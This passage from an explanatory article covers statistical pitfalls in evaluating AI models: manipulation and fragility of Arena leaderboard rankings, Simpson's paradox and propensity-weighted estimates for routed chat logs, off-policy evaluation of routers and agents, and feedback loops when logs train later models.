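Arena adopted some of the paper's recommendations and addressed other problems in its own way:

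| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Arena began giving battles less weight the more often they appear, which widened the margins of error |
| 5 August 2025 | It included battles with removed models in its published vote totals, though they had already counted towards the scores |
| 18 September 2025 | It began marking privately tested models as "preliminary" until they had enough votes from after their release |

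The September change went further than LMArena had promised in its reply, where it said it would mark scores as provisional only if a provider had tested more than 10 variants at once. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena also promises to publish a list of all retired models. Companies that want a score published just before a model's release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested.

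But companies can still test multiple variants and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

The policy also overstates what reweighting does when it says the scores stay unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". Reweighting corrects for how often each pair is compared only if every pair has some chance of being compared on the current mix of prompts. A removed model can no longer be compared on current prompts, but Arena still counts its old battles.

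### Weaknesses that fairer policies would leave

A platform can reverse its choices about private testing, sampling rates and unannounced removals. But even if it treated every provider equally, its ranking would still depend on a limited number of votes and on whichever models and prompts people submitted.

Hays and colleagues studied companies that openly submit several copies of one model. They proved that, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes voters perfectly, extra copies can help a company that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy collects its own votes, so each is another chance to score high by luck. They propose asking companies to rank their own models. If the votes contradict a company's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, which removes most of the benefit of a lucky copy. Unlimited votes would remove the benefit entirely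 by eliminating luck, but most pairs on Arena have been compared only tens or hundreds of times.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. It notes that a Bradley-Terry ranking works like a *Borda count*, an election rule that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the others on the ballot. Changing which candidates are on the ballot can therefore reverse the order of two others, as C did in the example.

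| Method | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Voting dishonestly, with up to 10,000 added votes | 20 places |
| Adding 10 copies of another model that the favoured model beats unusually often | 15 places |
| Asking only in a language that suits the favoured model, and voting honestly | 15 places |
| Adding copies and choosing prompts together | 45 places |

Extra battles in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Those votes would be hard to reject as fraudulent, because each one records a real preference. A platform could group prompts by type and give each group a fixed weight, but it would first have to decide which groups matter.

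These are the largest effects among the 55 models, and most models moved much less. The team didn't try to manipulate the live site, whose main text ranking has more than 5 million votes. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed for a given rise grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same rise in that ranking would take about 50 times as many. Smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the test data.

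Some of the effect occurred without any manipulation. Including or excluding one family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, moved unrelated models by up to four places. Deleting the same number of battles at random produced part of this shift, but not all of it.

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, then deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores.

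| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, answers that use web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An unexpected loss lowers a score more than a loss to an equal. If the fitted scores gave a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss falls 0.9 wins short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 in an even match.

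Huang and colleagues looked for the worst case, so their result doesn't mean that two typical votes would change the leader. It shows that two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied and that the ranking had to put one of them first. The basketball result shows that the problem isn't limited to AI or to careless voters. MT-bench was more robust, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully chosen questions, though it also compared only six models.

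Arena now publishes a *rank spread*, the best and worst rank each model could have given the margins of error in all the models' scores. Arena calculates a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its own highest plausible score. On the mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's spread ran from 1st to 29th, according to Sargent and colleagues. These spreads account for uncertainty from the limited number of votes, but not for errors caused by removing models or by changes in the mix of prompts.

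### What to ask of a published ranking

A reader first needs to know how often each pair of models was compared and with what probability the platform chose that pair. Direct results provide a check on the score gap between two models that have been compared many times, but if they have never been compared, the gap depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry assumption and the opponents they share. For a model that the platform tested before release, the reader also needs to know how many variants the company tried and how many votes came after the release.

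Removal dates show whether two models were scored in the same period. If an important opponent was removed before one of them was added, or before the prompts changed, the platform should recalculate the ranking without the votes involving that opponent. If the two models then switched places, that would mean their order depends on the removed model. The platform can also recalculate the ranking using only recent votes on the models still available, although the margins of error will be wider.

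Readers should also compare the mix of prompts over time with their own requests. Arena publishes separate rankings for areas such as coding, law and medicine, which are more relevant to a hospital or a law firm than the overall ranking. But each category has fewer votes, and the mathematics leaderboard shows that a narrow ranking may do little to establish which models are better.

The platform should say whether a fallback model could have written any of the answers, and whether it counts comparisons in which a model refused, since voters rarely choose refusals. In July 2026, Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. Arena did not mention the main text leaderboard in its announcement, so readers comparing the scores would need to ask whether the text score still included votes from June, when the model had different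 safety classifiers.

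## Judging a model from requests a router chose to send it

Arena's voters see two models answer the same request. In an ordinary chat, a router sends each request to only one model, so the log has no second answer to compare. This allows the confounding that put the reasoning model last in the thousand-request example.

Suppose a product receives 1,000 hard requests and 1,000 easy ones. Its router sends 80% of the hard requests and 20% of the easy ones to model S, which is strong and expensive. The rest go to model W, which is weaker and cheaper.

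| | Hard requests satisfied | Easy requests satisfied | Satisfied in the log | If it answered all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 480 of 800 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 66% | 75% |
| Model W | 100 of 200 (50%) | 680 of 800 (85%) | 78% | 67.5% |

W's satisfaction rate in the log is 12 points higher than S's, although S is better at both kinds of request and would lead by 7.5 points if each model answered every request. If the provider retired S because of its 66% satisfaction rate, the number of satisfied requests would fall from 1,440 to 1,350.

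### Simpson's paradox in medicine and recommendations

This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a difference that appears within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) gives a medical example. In a study of 700 patients with kidney stones, treatment A worked more often than treatment B for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Yet B had the higher success rate overall, 83% against 78%, because doctors mostly gave it to patients with small stones. Weighting each stone size by its share of all patients gives about 83% for A and 78% for B.

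Recommender systems can cause a similar problem when researchers use their logs to test other recommenders, because popular items get many ratings partly because they are shown so often. Jadidinejad and colleagues compared two methods, BPR and WMF, on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They used a score that rewards putting films the user liked near the top of a list. BPR scored higher overall, 0.373 to 0.369, but WMF scored higher on a subset containing 99% of the ratings, 0.350 to 0.339. BPR's overall lead came from the other 1%, which covered four heavily rated films.

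This case is less clear-cut than the kidney stones, because BPR really did do better on those four films, and someone could reasonably argue that the films should count heavily if people watch them often. Two other datasets allow a firmer test, because their users also rated randomly chosen items. In each, the researchers found a pair of methods whose ranking on the logged ratings was reversed on the random ones.

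The researchers then ranked 104 recommenders and checked each ranking against the one from the random ratings. On the LaunchCast song ratings, the ordinary test put about 81% of pairs of recommenders in the right order. Their own method splits the ratings by how often the system had probably shown each item, scores each group separately and weights the scores by group size. It got about 86% of pairs right. On a much smaller set of coat ratings, the figures were 60% and 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

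### Weighting each answer by its propensity

Splitting the log into groups is easy when only one factor influenced the router. *Inverse propensity weighting* also works when many factors did, provided the analyst knows how likely the router was to send each request to the model that answered it. The method gives an answer more weight the lower that probability was, as the correction for uneven sampling on Arena does.

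Let *N* be the number of requests to all models, let *y* be 1 if an answer satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't, and let *p* be the probability that the router would send that request to the model being judged. Then:

**estimated quality = (1/*N*) × the sum of *y*/*p* over the requests the model received**

The router sent S hard requests with probability 0.8, so each answer S gave to a hard request counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 answers. Each answer to an easy request counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The 480 satisfied hard requests become 600 and the 180 satisfied easy ones become 900, for a total of 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%. The weights are reversed for W, so its 100 satisfied hard requests become 500 and its 680 satisfied easy ones become 850, for a total of 1,350 out of 2,000, or 67.5%.

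The method works because a request with probability *p* of reaching the model counts 1/*p* times if it does. The two factors cancel, so on average the request contributes exactly *y*, as it would if the model had answered everything. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this holds for any rule of assignment, as long as every probability is above zero. This condition, called *overlap*, means that every model being judged must have had some chance of receiving each kind of request.

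The provider can use the same log to estimate how well an undeployed router would perform, which is the usual aim of *off-policy evaluation*. Each weight is then the new router's probability of choosing the logged model, divided by the old router's probability of choosing it. If a new router sent every hard request to S and every easy one to W, the estimate would be 600 plus 850 satisfied requests, or 72.5%. The existing router achieves 72%, and S alone would achieve 75%. The provider would therefore need a reason other than quality, such as cost, to use either router instead of S alone.

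### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

The plain formula is sensitive to chance variation in how many requests S receives. Suppose S happens to receive 220 easy requests instead of the expected 200, and satisfies 198 of them. The formula counts those 198 as 990, so its estimate for S rises from 75% to 79.5%, although S has answered no better than before.

The *self-normalised* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. The extra 20 requests raise that sum from 2,000 to 2,100, so the estimate is 1,590 out of 2,100, or 75.7%. Unlike the plain formula, this version also can't give a success rate above 100%, but it has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

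A *doubly robust* estimate combines weighting with a second source of information, a statistical model that predicts how well each AI model will do on each request. It starts from the average prediction over all requests and then uses the log to correct it:

**estimate = average prediction + (1/*N*) × the sum of (*y* − prediction)/*p* over the requests the model received**

Suppose the predictions for S are too high, at 70% for hard requests and 95% for easy ones, for an average of 82.5%. In the log, S satisfied 80 fewer hard requests and 10 fewer easy ones than predicted. Weighting the hard requests by 1.25 and the easy ones by 5 gives a shortfall of 150 out of 2,000, or 7.5 points. Subtracting this from the average brings the estimate back to 75%.

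Here the correct propensities made up for bad predictions. Good predictions also make up for wrong propensities, because the errors in the second part of the formula then average zero, however they are weighted. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that if both are somewhat wrong, their errors are multiplied together. Suppose an analyst believes that S receives easy requests with probability 0.25, but the true probability is 0.2. S's true success rate on easy requests is 90%. Plain weighting gives an estimate of 72%, the predictions alone give 95%, and the doubly robust method gives 91%.

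Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on nine public classification datasets, revealing the result of only one randomly chosen option for each example. Estimates from predictions alone were much more biased than those from plain weighting or the doubly robust method, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than those from plain weighting. The researchers knew the exact propensities, so the tests didn't show how well the method works when the propensities are wrong.

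### How small propensities increase the error

The smaller a model's chance of receiving a certain kind of request, the more the estimate depends on a few answers. The table shows the margin of error for S's success on 1,000 easy requests, assuming a true rate of 90% and predictions that are 5 points too high:

| Probability that S gets an easy request | Weight of each answer | Expected answers from S | Margin, plain weighting | Margin, doubly robust |
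|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 500 | ±6 points | ±3 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 200 | ±12 points | ±4 points |
| 0.05 | 20 | 50 | ±26 points | ±8 points |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | ±59 points | ±19 points |

Good predictions reduce the margin of error a lot, but an estimate based on only ten answers is still imprecise. In Dudík and colleagues' formula, the variance that weighting adds grows with (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1 when the propensity *p* is 0.5 and 99 when it is 0.01.

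Analysts often *clip* the weights, which means capping them at a maximum. With a maximum of 20, an answer that should count 100 times counts only 20 times. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but gives too little influence to the kinds of requests the model rarely received. Schnabel and colleagues' error bound suggests that clipping can be worthwhile when it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

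Random assignment doesn't guarantee precise estimates. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the policy under evaluation uses only the ten best options. With only 1,000 records from a policy that picked evenly among all the options, the estimates were often extremely high or low because so few records involved those ten.

### Tests where the right answer was known

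To test weighting, Schnabel and colleagues took MovieLens film ratings and filled in the missing ones with a statistical model, so that they had a complete set to check against. Then they hid all but about 5% of the ratings, making low ones much less likely to be visible, as happens when people watch mainly films they expect to like. They used the visible ratings to judge several programs that predict ratings, including two with deliberate faults. One predicted five stars for some films rated one, and the other did so for some films rated four.

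| Program's fault | True average error | Error in the visible ratings | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star films rated five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some four-star films rated five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The visible ratings made the worse program look about 16 times as accurate as the better one, because people had rated few of the films it got wrong. Weighting the ratings gave almost exactly the true error for both programs, but in this test the researchers had set the propensities themselves.

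They also used the real LaunchCast ratings, estimating the propensities from the ratings of songs listeners had chosen and 5% of the ratings of randomly selected songs. Training a recommender with weights based on these propensities cut its mean squared error on the remaining 95% from 1.89 to 0.99.

Yet Jadidinejad and colleagues, working with the same song data, found that weighting did not rank their 104 recommenders significantly better than the ordinary test did. They blame a few extreme weights. Their propensities were also cruder. They estimated them from each song's popularity and assumed they were the same for every listener, so the estimates couldn't reflect that a particular listener is more likely to rate a song they love. Together, the two results suggest that the formula works well only when the propensities are accurate, which is a strong reason for providers to log them when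 the router chooses a model.

When a system assigns options at random with equal probability, analysts can use a simpler method called *replay*. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested it on Yahoo's front page, where some visitors saw a randomly chosen main story. From those visits, they kept only the records in which a new algorithm would have chosen the story the visitor saw. The click rate in these records estimates the rate the new algorithm would get.

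The log had about 40 million events from ten days in 2009. About 20 stories were available at any time, so replay kept roughly one record in 20. Yahoo was also running the algorithm under test on live visitors, and the click rates from replay were very close to the live ones, both for individual stories and for each day overall.

Further tests compared three algorithms that kept learning from clicks. The live versions had to follow unlogged business rules, such as showing a certain story during a certain period. These rules changed the click rates, but by a similar factor for each algorithm on a given day. Replay was therefore more reliable for ranking the algorithms than for predicting their exact click rates.

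Replay also puts algorithms that learn as they go at a disadvantage. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) notes that a news story stays active for a few hours to two days. With 20 stories, replay gives the algorithm only a twentieth of the clicks it would have had in that time, so stories go out of date before it has learned much about them. A router that trains continuously on new traffic would face the same disadvantage in a replay test.

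### What the GPT-5 router's training signals measure

The choices of GPT-5's router affect all three signals that OpenAI used to train it: model switches, preferred responses and measured correctness.

Users can switch only away from the model the router gave them. Someone who gets a fast answer and then selects the reasoning model is telling OpenAI that the first answer wasn't good enough. But someone who gets a fast, confident and wrong answer may not notice the error, and so doesn't switch. When the router sends an easy question to the reasoning model, the user may wait for the answer instead of switching. Switches therefore reveal some mistakes better than others. According to OpenAI, the router also responds to explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users who know to write that get the reasoning model without switching, so a count of switches misses people who asked for it.

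Preference rates depend on which requests each model received. If the provider in the example trained its router on the raw rates of 66% and 78%, the router would learn to send more requests to W. Moving S's 800 hard requests to W would leave 80 more users dissatisfied. Showing users both models' answers to the same request avoids this problem for that request. But if the product shows such pairs only when the router is unsure, the results provide little evidence about how the models compare on requests where the router is confident.

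Correctness is the easiest of the three to separate from the router's choices. If a computer can check the answer to a request, as with a maths problem, the provider can run both models on that request and compare their answers. Checking only the logged answers would not be enough, because each model answered only the requests the router sent it. The comparison is also limited to requests with checkable answers, which excludes most advice and creative writing.

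### Routers trained on one result per request

Most published routers learn from benchmarks in which every model has answered every question, but a deployed product has only the chosen model's result. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) tested how much this matters in *Causal LLM Routing*. They took SPROUT, a collection of 44,241 prompts with results from 13 models, and created an artificial log by keeping one model's result for each prompt, with a higher chance of keeping models that had answered it well. They then trained several routers on this log and tested them on prompts for which they knew every model's result.

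| How the router was trained | Accuracy with cost ignored |
|---|---|
| On the artificial log, ignoring how it was selected | 66.9% |
| On the log, predicting each model's results separately and picking the best | 83.3% |
| On the log, with doubly robust estimates and the paper's own training method | 85.0% |
| On every model's results | 86.0% |

The best router closed about 95% of the gap between ignoring the selection and having all the results. The simpler method in the second row also achieved most of that gain.

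The simulation was in one way easier than real routing, where a router might never send some requests to some models. If the benchmark scored accuracy from 0 to 1, the simulation's selection rule gave each of the 13 models at least a 3% chance of answering any prompt. The simulation was harder in another way, because the rule favoured models that had done well on that exact prompt. The routers' features could only partly predict which models those were, so the simulation didn't fully meet the paper's assumption that the features explain the selection.

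In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a router, BaRP, on data it collects itself. During training, BaRP picks a model partly at random and receives only that model's score and cost. On five kinds of task it averaged 73.6%, compared with 65.4% for the better of two routers trained on every model's results. It also did better on three kinds of task it hadn't trained on. This suggests that a router can learn well without seeing every model's answer, as long as it tries different models. The routers also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't show that less information is better.

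Once training ends, BaRP always sends a request to the model it scores highest. That makes sense for users, but the resulting log has no overlap, meaning no request had a chance of going to a different model. Nobody could use that log alone to check whether another model had become the better choice.

### An evaluation with real users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied these methods to user ratings of a health-coaching assistant's answers. Seven students uploaded data from their phones and watches, talked to the assistant over several days, and rated 280 of its 350 answers. Ozolcer and Bae kept the underlying language model the same and studied when the assistant should use a tool, for example to run code on the user's data or search the web.

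Answers that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 4.38 for the others. As with S and W, that gap could reflect the kinds of question that needed tools. The assistant hadn't recorded the probability of each choice, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated it from the conversation and the user's characteristics. They also adjusted for which answers users had rated, and clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

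Of the several rules compared, always using a tool had the highest estimated value, at 0.304 on a combined measure, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But its 95% range ran from 0.001 to 0.524 and overlapped with the range for never using one.

The result also depends on how the combined measure was built. It adds up user satisfaction, whether the tool worked, and features such as speed and clarity, with different weights for users with high and low health literacy. When the researchers estimated satisfaction separately, always using a tool was slightly worse than never using one, and it was also worse on an unweighted measure of the other two components. The headline result therefore reflects a judgement about what matters to each group, as well as the users' reactions.

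The estimates varied a lot between groups. For users with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. For users with high literacy and low confidence, it raised satisfaction by 0.5. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had at most one member, so these figures are closer to case studies than to findings about types of people. Still, they show why a provider considering a rule for everyone needs more than an average. Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn separately and don't claim that their estimates capture a rule's effect over a whole conversation.

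### When the router leaves nothing to chance

All these methods fail if the router always sends a certain kind of request to the same model. Suppose the router now sends every hard request to S and every easy one to W. The log shows that W satisfies 85% of easy requests but has no data on how W handles hard ones. W could satisfy anywhere from 42.5% of the full mix, if it failed every hard request, to 92.5%, if it satisfied them all.

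The weighting formulas still produce estimates, but neither matches the true rate of 67.5%. Every easy request had a propensity of 1, so plain weighting divides the 850 satisfied requests by all 2,000 and gives 42.5%. The self-normalised version divides by the 1,000 requests W received and gives 85%. A doubly robust estimate would depend entirely on the prediction model for the hard requests.

A fixed rule can look random to someone who doesn't know it. Suppose the router sends hard requests of more than 50 words to S and shorter ones to W, and 80% of hard requests are long. An analyst who groups requests only by difficulty sees an 80–20 split and calculates propensities of 0.8 and 0.2. But the true propensities are 0 or 1, because length alone determines which model gets a hard request. An analyst who knows the rule can compare hard requests just above and just below 50 words, but the result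 may not apply to much longer ones.

### When the log omits a reason for the routing

Weighting also gives wrong results if something the analyst can't see affects both the router's choice and the quality of the answer. Suppose half of the 1,000 hard requests are very hard and half are moderately hard. The router detects the difference, but the log records only "hard".

| | Very hard (500) | Moderately hard (500) | Success in the log on all hard requests |
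|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent to S | 96% | 64% | |
| S's success | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| W's success | 30% | 70% | 66% |

The router still sends S 80% of the hard requests overall, including nearly all of the very hard ones. S is still 10 points better than W on both very hard and moderately hard requests. An analyst who uses propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 would estimate that S satisfies 73% of the full mix and W 75.5%, so the better model looks worse again. With the true propensities for very hard and moderately hard requests, the estimates return to 75% for S and 67.5% for W.

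OpenAI says GPT-5's router considers the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent. If the log for a router like this stores only each request's topic, an analyst can't reconstruct the propensities, which are the router's probabilities of sending a given request to each model. A provider can prevent this problem by recording those probabilities.

When users choose the model themselves, nobody knows the probability that a given request will go to each model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise writing, selects a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. The log doesn't record the reader's taste, so its ratings overstate how much other readers would like that model.

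Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining the log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and with new answers from rerunning every model on stored requests. The experiment shows how people in general rate a given answer to a given request. The provider applies the scoring rule learned from it to the new answers and averages the scores. They prove that the experiment and the new answers are enough to find each model's true value. The log can make the estimate more precise but isn't needed to make it valid.

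The proof requires the rerun to match what the model would have done in the product, including any documents or tools it had access to. The experiment must also cover the same kinds of request and answer, and people must judge answers the same way throughout. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log and found that none was best in every case. Their method covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's tastes also influence what the model is asked next.

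### Long tasks and the replay gap

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as opening a file, changing some code and running a test. Each step affects what the agent sees next. If a router can switch models partway through a task, the log records only what happened after the choices the router made.

Weighting works in principle, but the analyst has to multiply the probabilities of the router's choices at every step. If a router tosses a coin at each step to pick between two models, a particular sequence of ten choices turns up in about one task in 1,000, while a particular sequence of 50 turns up in about one in a million billion, too rarely to expect it in any log.

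Some evaluations avoid this with the assumption that a model which did well on a whole task would also do well if it took over partway through. Gonuguntla (2026) tested that assumption in *The Replay Gap* by switching models partway through tasks and letting the agents continue. The agents had 50 steps to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. One used a model with 4 billion weights and the other a model with 14 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family.

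An agent first worked on a bug until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then returned to the points 30% and 70% of the way through, rebuilt the state of the software by repeating the agent's commands, and gave the other model the history so far. Rebuilding produced one mismatch in 11,702 repeated commands. As a control, the original model also continued a second time from the same points, since a model may not do the same thing twice even without a switch.

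The table shows how much of the original run still held after each point, measured as the share of the remaining commands that came before the first difference:

| Switch | Point in the task | After switching models | Same model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 39% | 86% |

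After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs differed from the original at the first command. An evaluator who used the old log would therefore judge the new model at almost every later step in a situation that never arose in its own run. Late switches changed less because more of the work was already finished.

The control runs often differed from the original too, so the log was a poor guide even to what the same model would do next time. This was especially true of the small model, whose control runs differed 90% to 96% of the time even though Gonuguntla had used a setting that is supposed to make a model's output repeatable.

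The measure probably overstates how much the work changed, because it compares the exact text of commands and counts two as different even when they do the same thing. The controls only partly correct for this, since commands from two different models are more likely to differ in this way than commands from the same model.

Gonuguntla also checked whether the logs could predict success. For each switch, the prediction was the new model's result when it did the whole task alone. This was right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every attempt failed. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. Three were successes predicted as failures, and two were failures predicted as successes. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

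Five cases are too few to say how often such predictions fail. The models solved at most 3% of the bugs, so the results may not apply to stronger agents that usually succeed. Gonuguntla acknowledges that the study didn't show that replay ranks routers in the wrong order. But the study is strong evidence that the logged steps stop being valid after a switch, and that finding doesn't depend on how capable the agents are. The criticism doesn't apply to single questions, where looking up each model's recorded answer is sound because the question stays the same whichever model gets it.

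The reliable alternative is to run the tasks with the switches, which costs much more than reading a log. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a cheaper substitute, a program that learns from logged tasks how the environment responds and then simulates the new agent's steps. This avoids multiplying probabilities, but any mistakes in the simulation affect the result. Li and colleagues preferred replay to simulators for that reason, although they studied single clicks, where replay is valid. Runs like Gonuguntla's could check whether a simulator predicts the results of real switches.

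### Checks before trusting a weighted estimate

Before relying on a weighted estimate, an analyst should find out how many answers it really rests on. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, where *w* is the weight of each answer:

**effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)**

In the original example, S has 800 answers with a weight of 1.25 and 200 with a weight of 5. Its effective sample size is 2,000² / 6,250, or 640, so its 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. If the router had sent S 99% of the hard requests and 1% of the easy ones, the effective sample size would be only about 40.

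The distribution of the weights shows where the loss comes from. In that second case, ten easy answers carry half of the total weight, and each can move the estimate by 5 points, so the analyst should read them individually to check for wrong labels. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with different limits on the weights. If clipping at 20 and clipping at 50 put different models first, the analyst can't tell from the log which model is better.

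A large effective sample size doesn't prove overlap. When the router sent every easy request and no hard ones to W, all of W's weights were 1, so its effective sample size was 1,000 out of 1,000. Two other checks would reveal the problem. W's weights should add up to roughly the total number of requests, which was 2,000, but they add up to only 1,000. A table of answers by model and type of request would also show zero answers from W on hard requests. The analyst can then either limit the conclusion to easy requests or report the full range from 42.5% to 92.5%.

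Estimated propensities also need to be checked. Among requests with an estimated 20% chance of going to S, about 20% should have gone there. Ozolcer and Bae ran this kind of check and found average errors of about 16 percentage points for the choice of tool and 5 for the style of the answer. The error for the choice of tool is large enough to matter when the weights depend on these estimates.

None of these checks can detect a reason for the routing that the log omits. In the example with very hard and moderately hard requests, S's effective sample size is still 640, its weights add up to 2,000, both models have plenty of hard and easy requests, and exactly 80% of the hard requests went to S, as estimated, yet the estimate ranks the wrong model first. To discover the mistake, the provider would have to record the information the router used, or compare the models on requests that the router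 didn't assign.

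## When the data train the next model

A provider that misreads one month's log may make one bad decision. If it also uses the log to divide next month's traffic or train the next model, the bias carries over into the data it collects afterwards. The provider can then overlook a good model for years, even if every user rates every answer honestly.

### Twenty-eight rounds to reach half

Suppose model A gets 90% of a product's traffic and satisfies 60% of its users, while model B gets 10% and satisfies 65%. Both receive the same mix of requests, and every user leaves a rating. For every 1,000 answers the product gives, A gets 540 positive ratings and B gets 65.

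If the provider divides the next round's traffic in proportion to these counts, B's share rises to 6.5 / 60.5, or 10.7%. Each further round multiplies the ratio of B's traffic to A's by 65/60:

**B's traffic / A's traffic after *n* rounds = (10/90) × (65/60)ⁿ**

| Round | B's share of traffic | Users satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 19.8% | 61.0% |
| 20 | 35.5% | 61.8% |
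| 27 | 49.1% | 62.5% |
| 28 | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| 50 | 85.9% | 64.3% |

The better model takes 28 rounds to reach half of the traffic. With monthly rounds, that is more than two years, longer than the 641 days that ChatGPT offered GPT-4o.

If the provider instead gives all the traffic to the model with the most positive ratings, A wins 54 to 6.5 and B never gets another request. Even if B satisfied everyone, it would lose 54 to 10. At its actual quality, B would need more than 48% of the traffic to win.

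Adding up all the ratings since launch is nearly as bad. Each time A's total doubles, B's grows by a factor of about 2.12, so B's total rises by only about 6% relative to A's. A's total would have to double 38 times before B caught up.

All three rules wrongly count positive ratings without dividing by the number of answers. In the first round, dividing gives 60% for A and 65% for B, and with 10,000 answers the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 3 points. Few providers would make this mistake when comparing two models directly, but it is easier to miss in training. If the provider trains a new model on every answer that got a positive rating, 89% of the examples come from A.

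### Police patrols and the records they produce

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied almost the same arithmetic in software that directs police patrols. Programs such as PredPol predict crime from past incidents. Officers then find crimes in the areas they patrol, and the program learns from the records of those crimes.

The paper models this as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day, a randomly drawn ball determines where an officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gets another ball of that colour.

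When both areas have the same crime rate, chance determines the long-run division of patrols, and the odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with nine red balls and one black one, the red area will get 90% of patrols in the long run, on average. If crime rates are 10% and 11%, the area with 11% eventually gets all the patrols. This can take extremely long, as with ratings added up since launch, but dropping old records speeds it up, and PredPol gives recent incidents more weight.

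This outcome is a failure for the police, because the area they abandon has almost as much crime. A provider may be glad to send everyone to the better model, so the harm in that case is more the delay and no longer getting any new evidence about the other model.

The correction is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area, the program drops 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The same rule leaves model A with 5.4 positive ratings and model B with 5.85. B's share of traffic rises to 52% in one round and stays there, matching the ratio of 65 to 60. Weighting each record by the inverse of the patrol rate has the same effect without discarding data. Analysts use this method, called propensity weighting, on routed logs. Neither method helps a model that gets no traffic.

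Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland. In one pair of areas, the area with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn eventually sent it nearly all of them, while the corrected one settled near the right share. PredPol's predictions varied widely from run to run. After the researchers filtered its inputs in the same way, its predictions were still noisy but centred on roughly the right value.

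Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop because those reports don't depend on where the police patrol. If reports count as much as discoveries, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of the patrols, which is only 3 percentage points too high. But all these results assume that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in both areas. The equivalent assumption for chatbots is that users of both models are equally willing to rate responses, which often isn't true.

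### What repeated retraining does to recommendations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving each round. Every user picked one item per round, based on their own tastes and how high the system ranked each item. The paper compared six recommenders. Four used popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or patterns in past behaviour, one ranked items at random, and an ideal one ranked them by how much each user would enjoy them.

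The researchers trained the systems either once, after 50 rounds, or repeatedly, in every round after the tenth. To measure variety, they paired similar users and compared the overlap in each pair's choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it kept growing for every system except the random one, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices.

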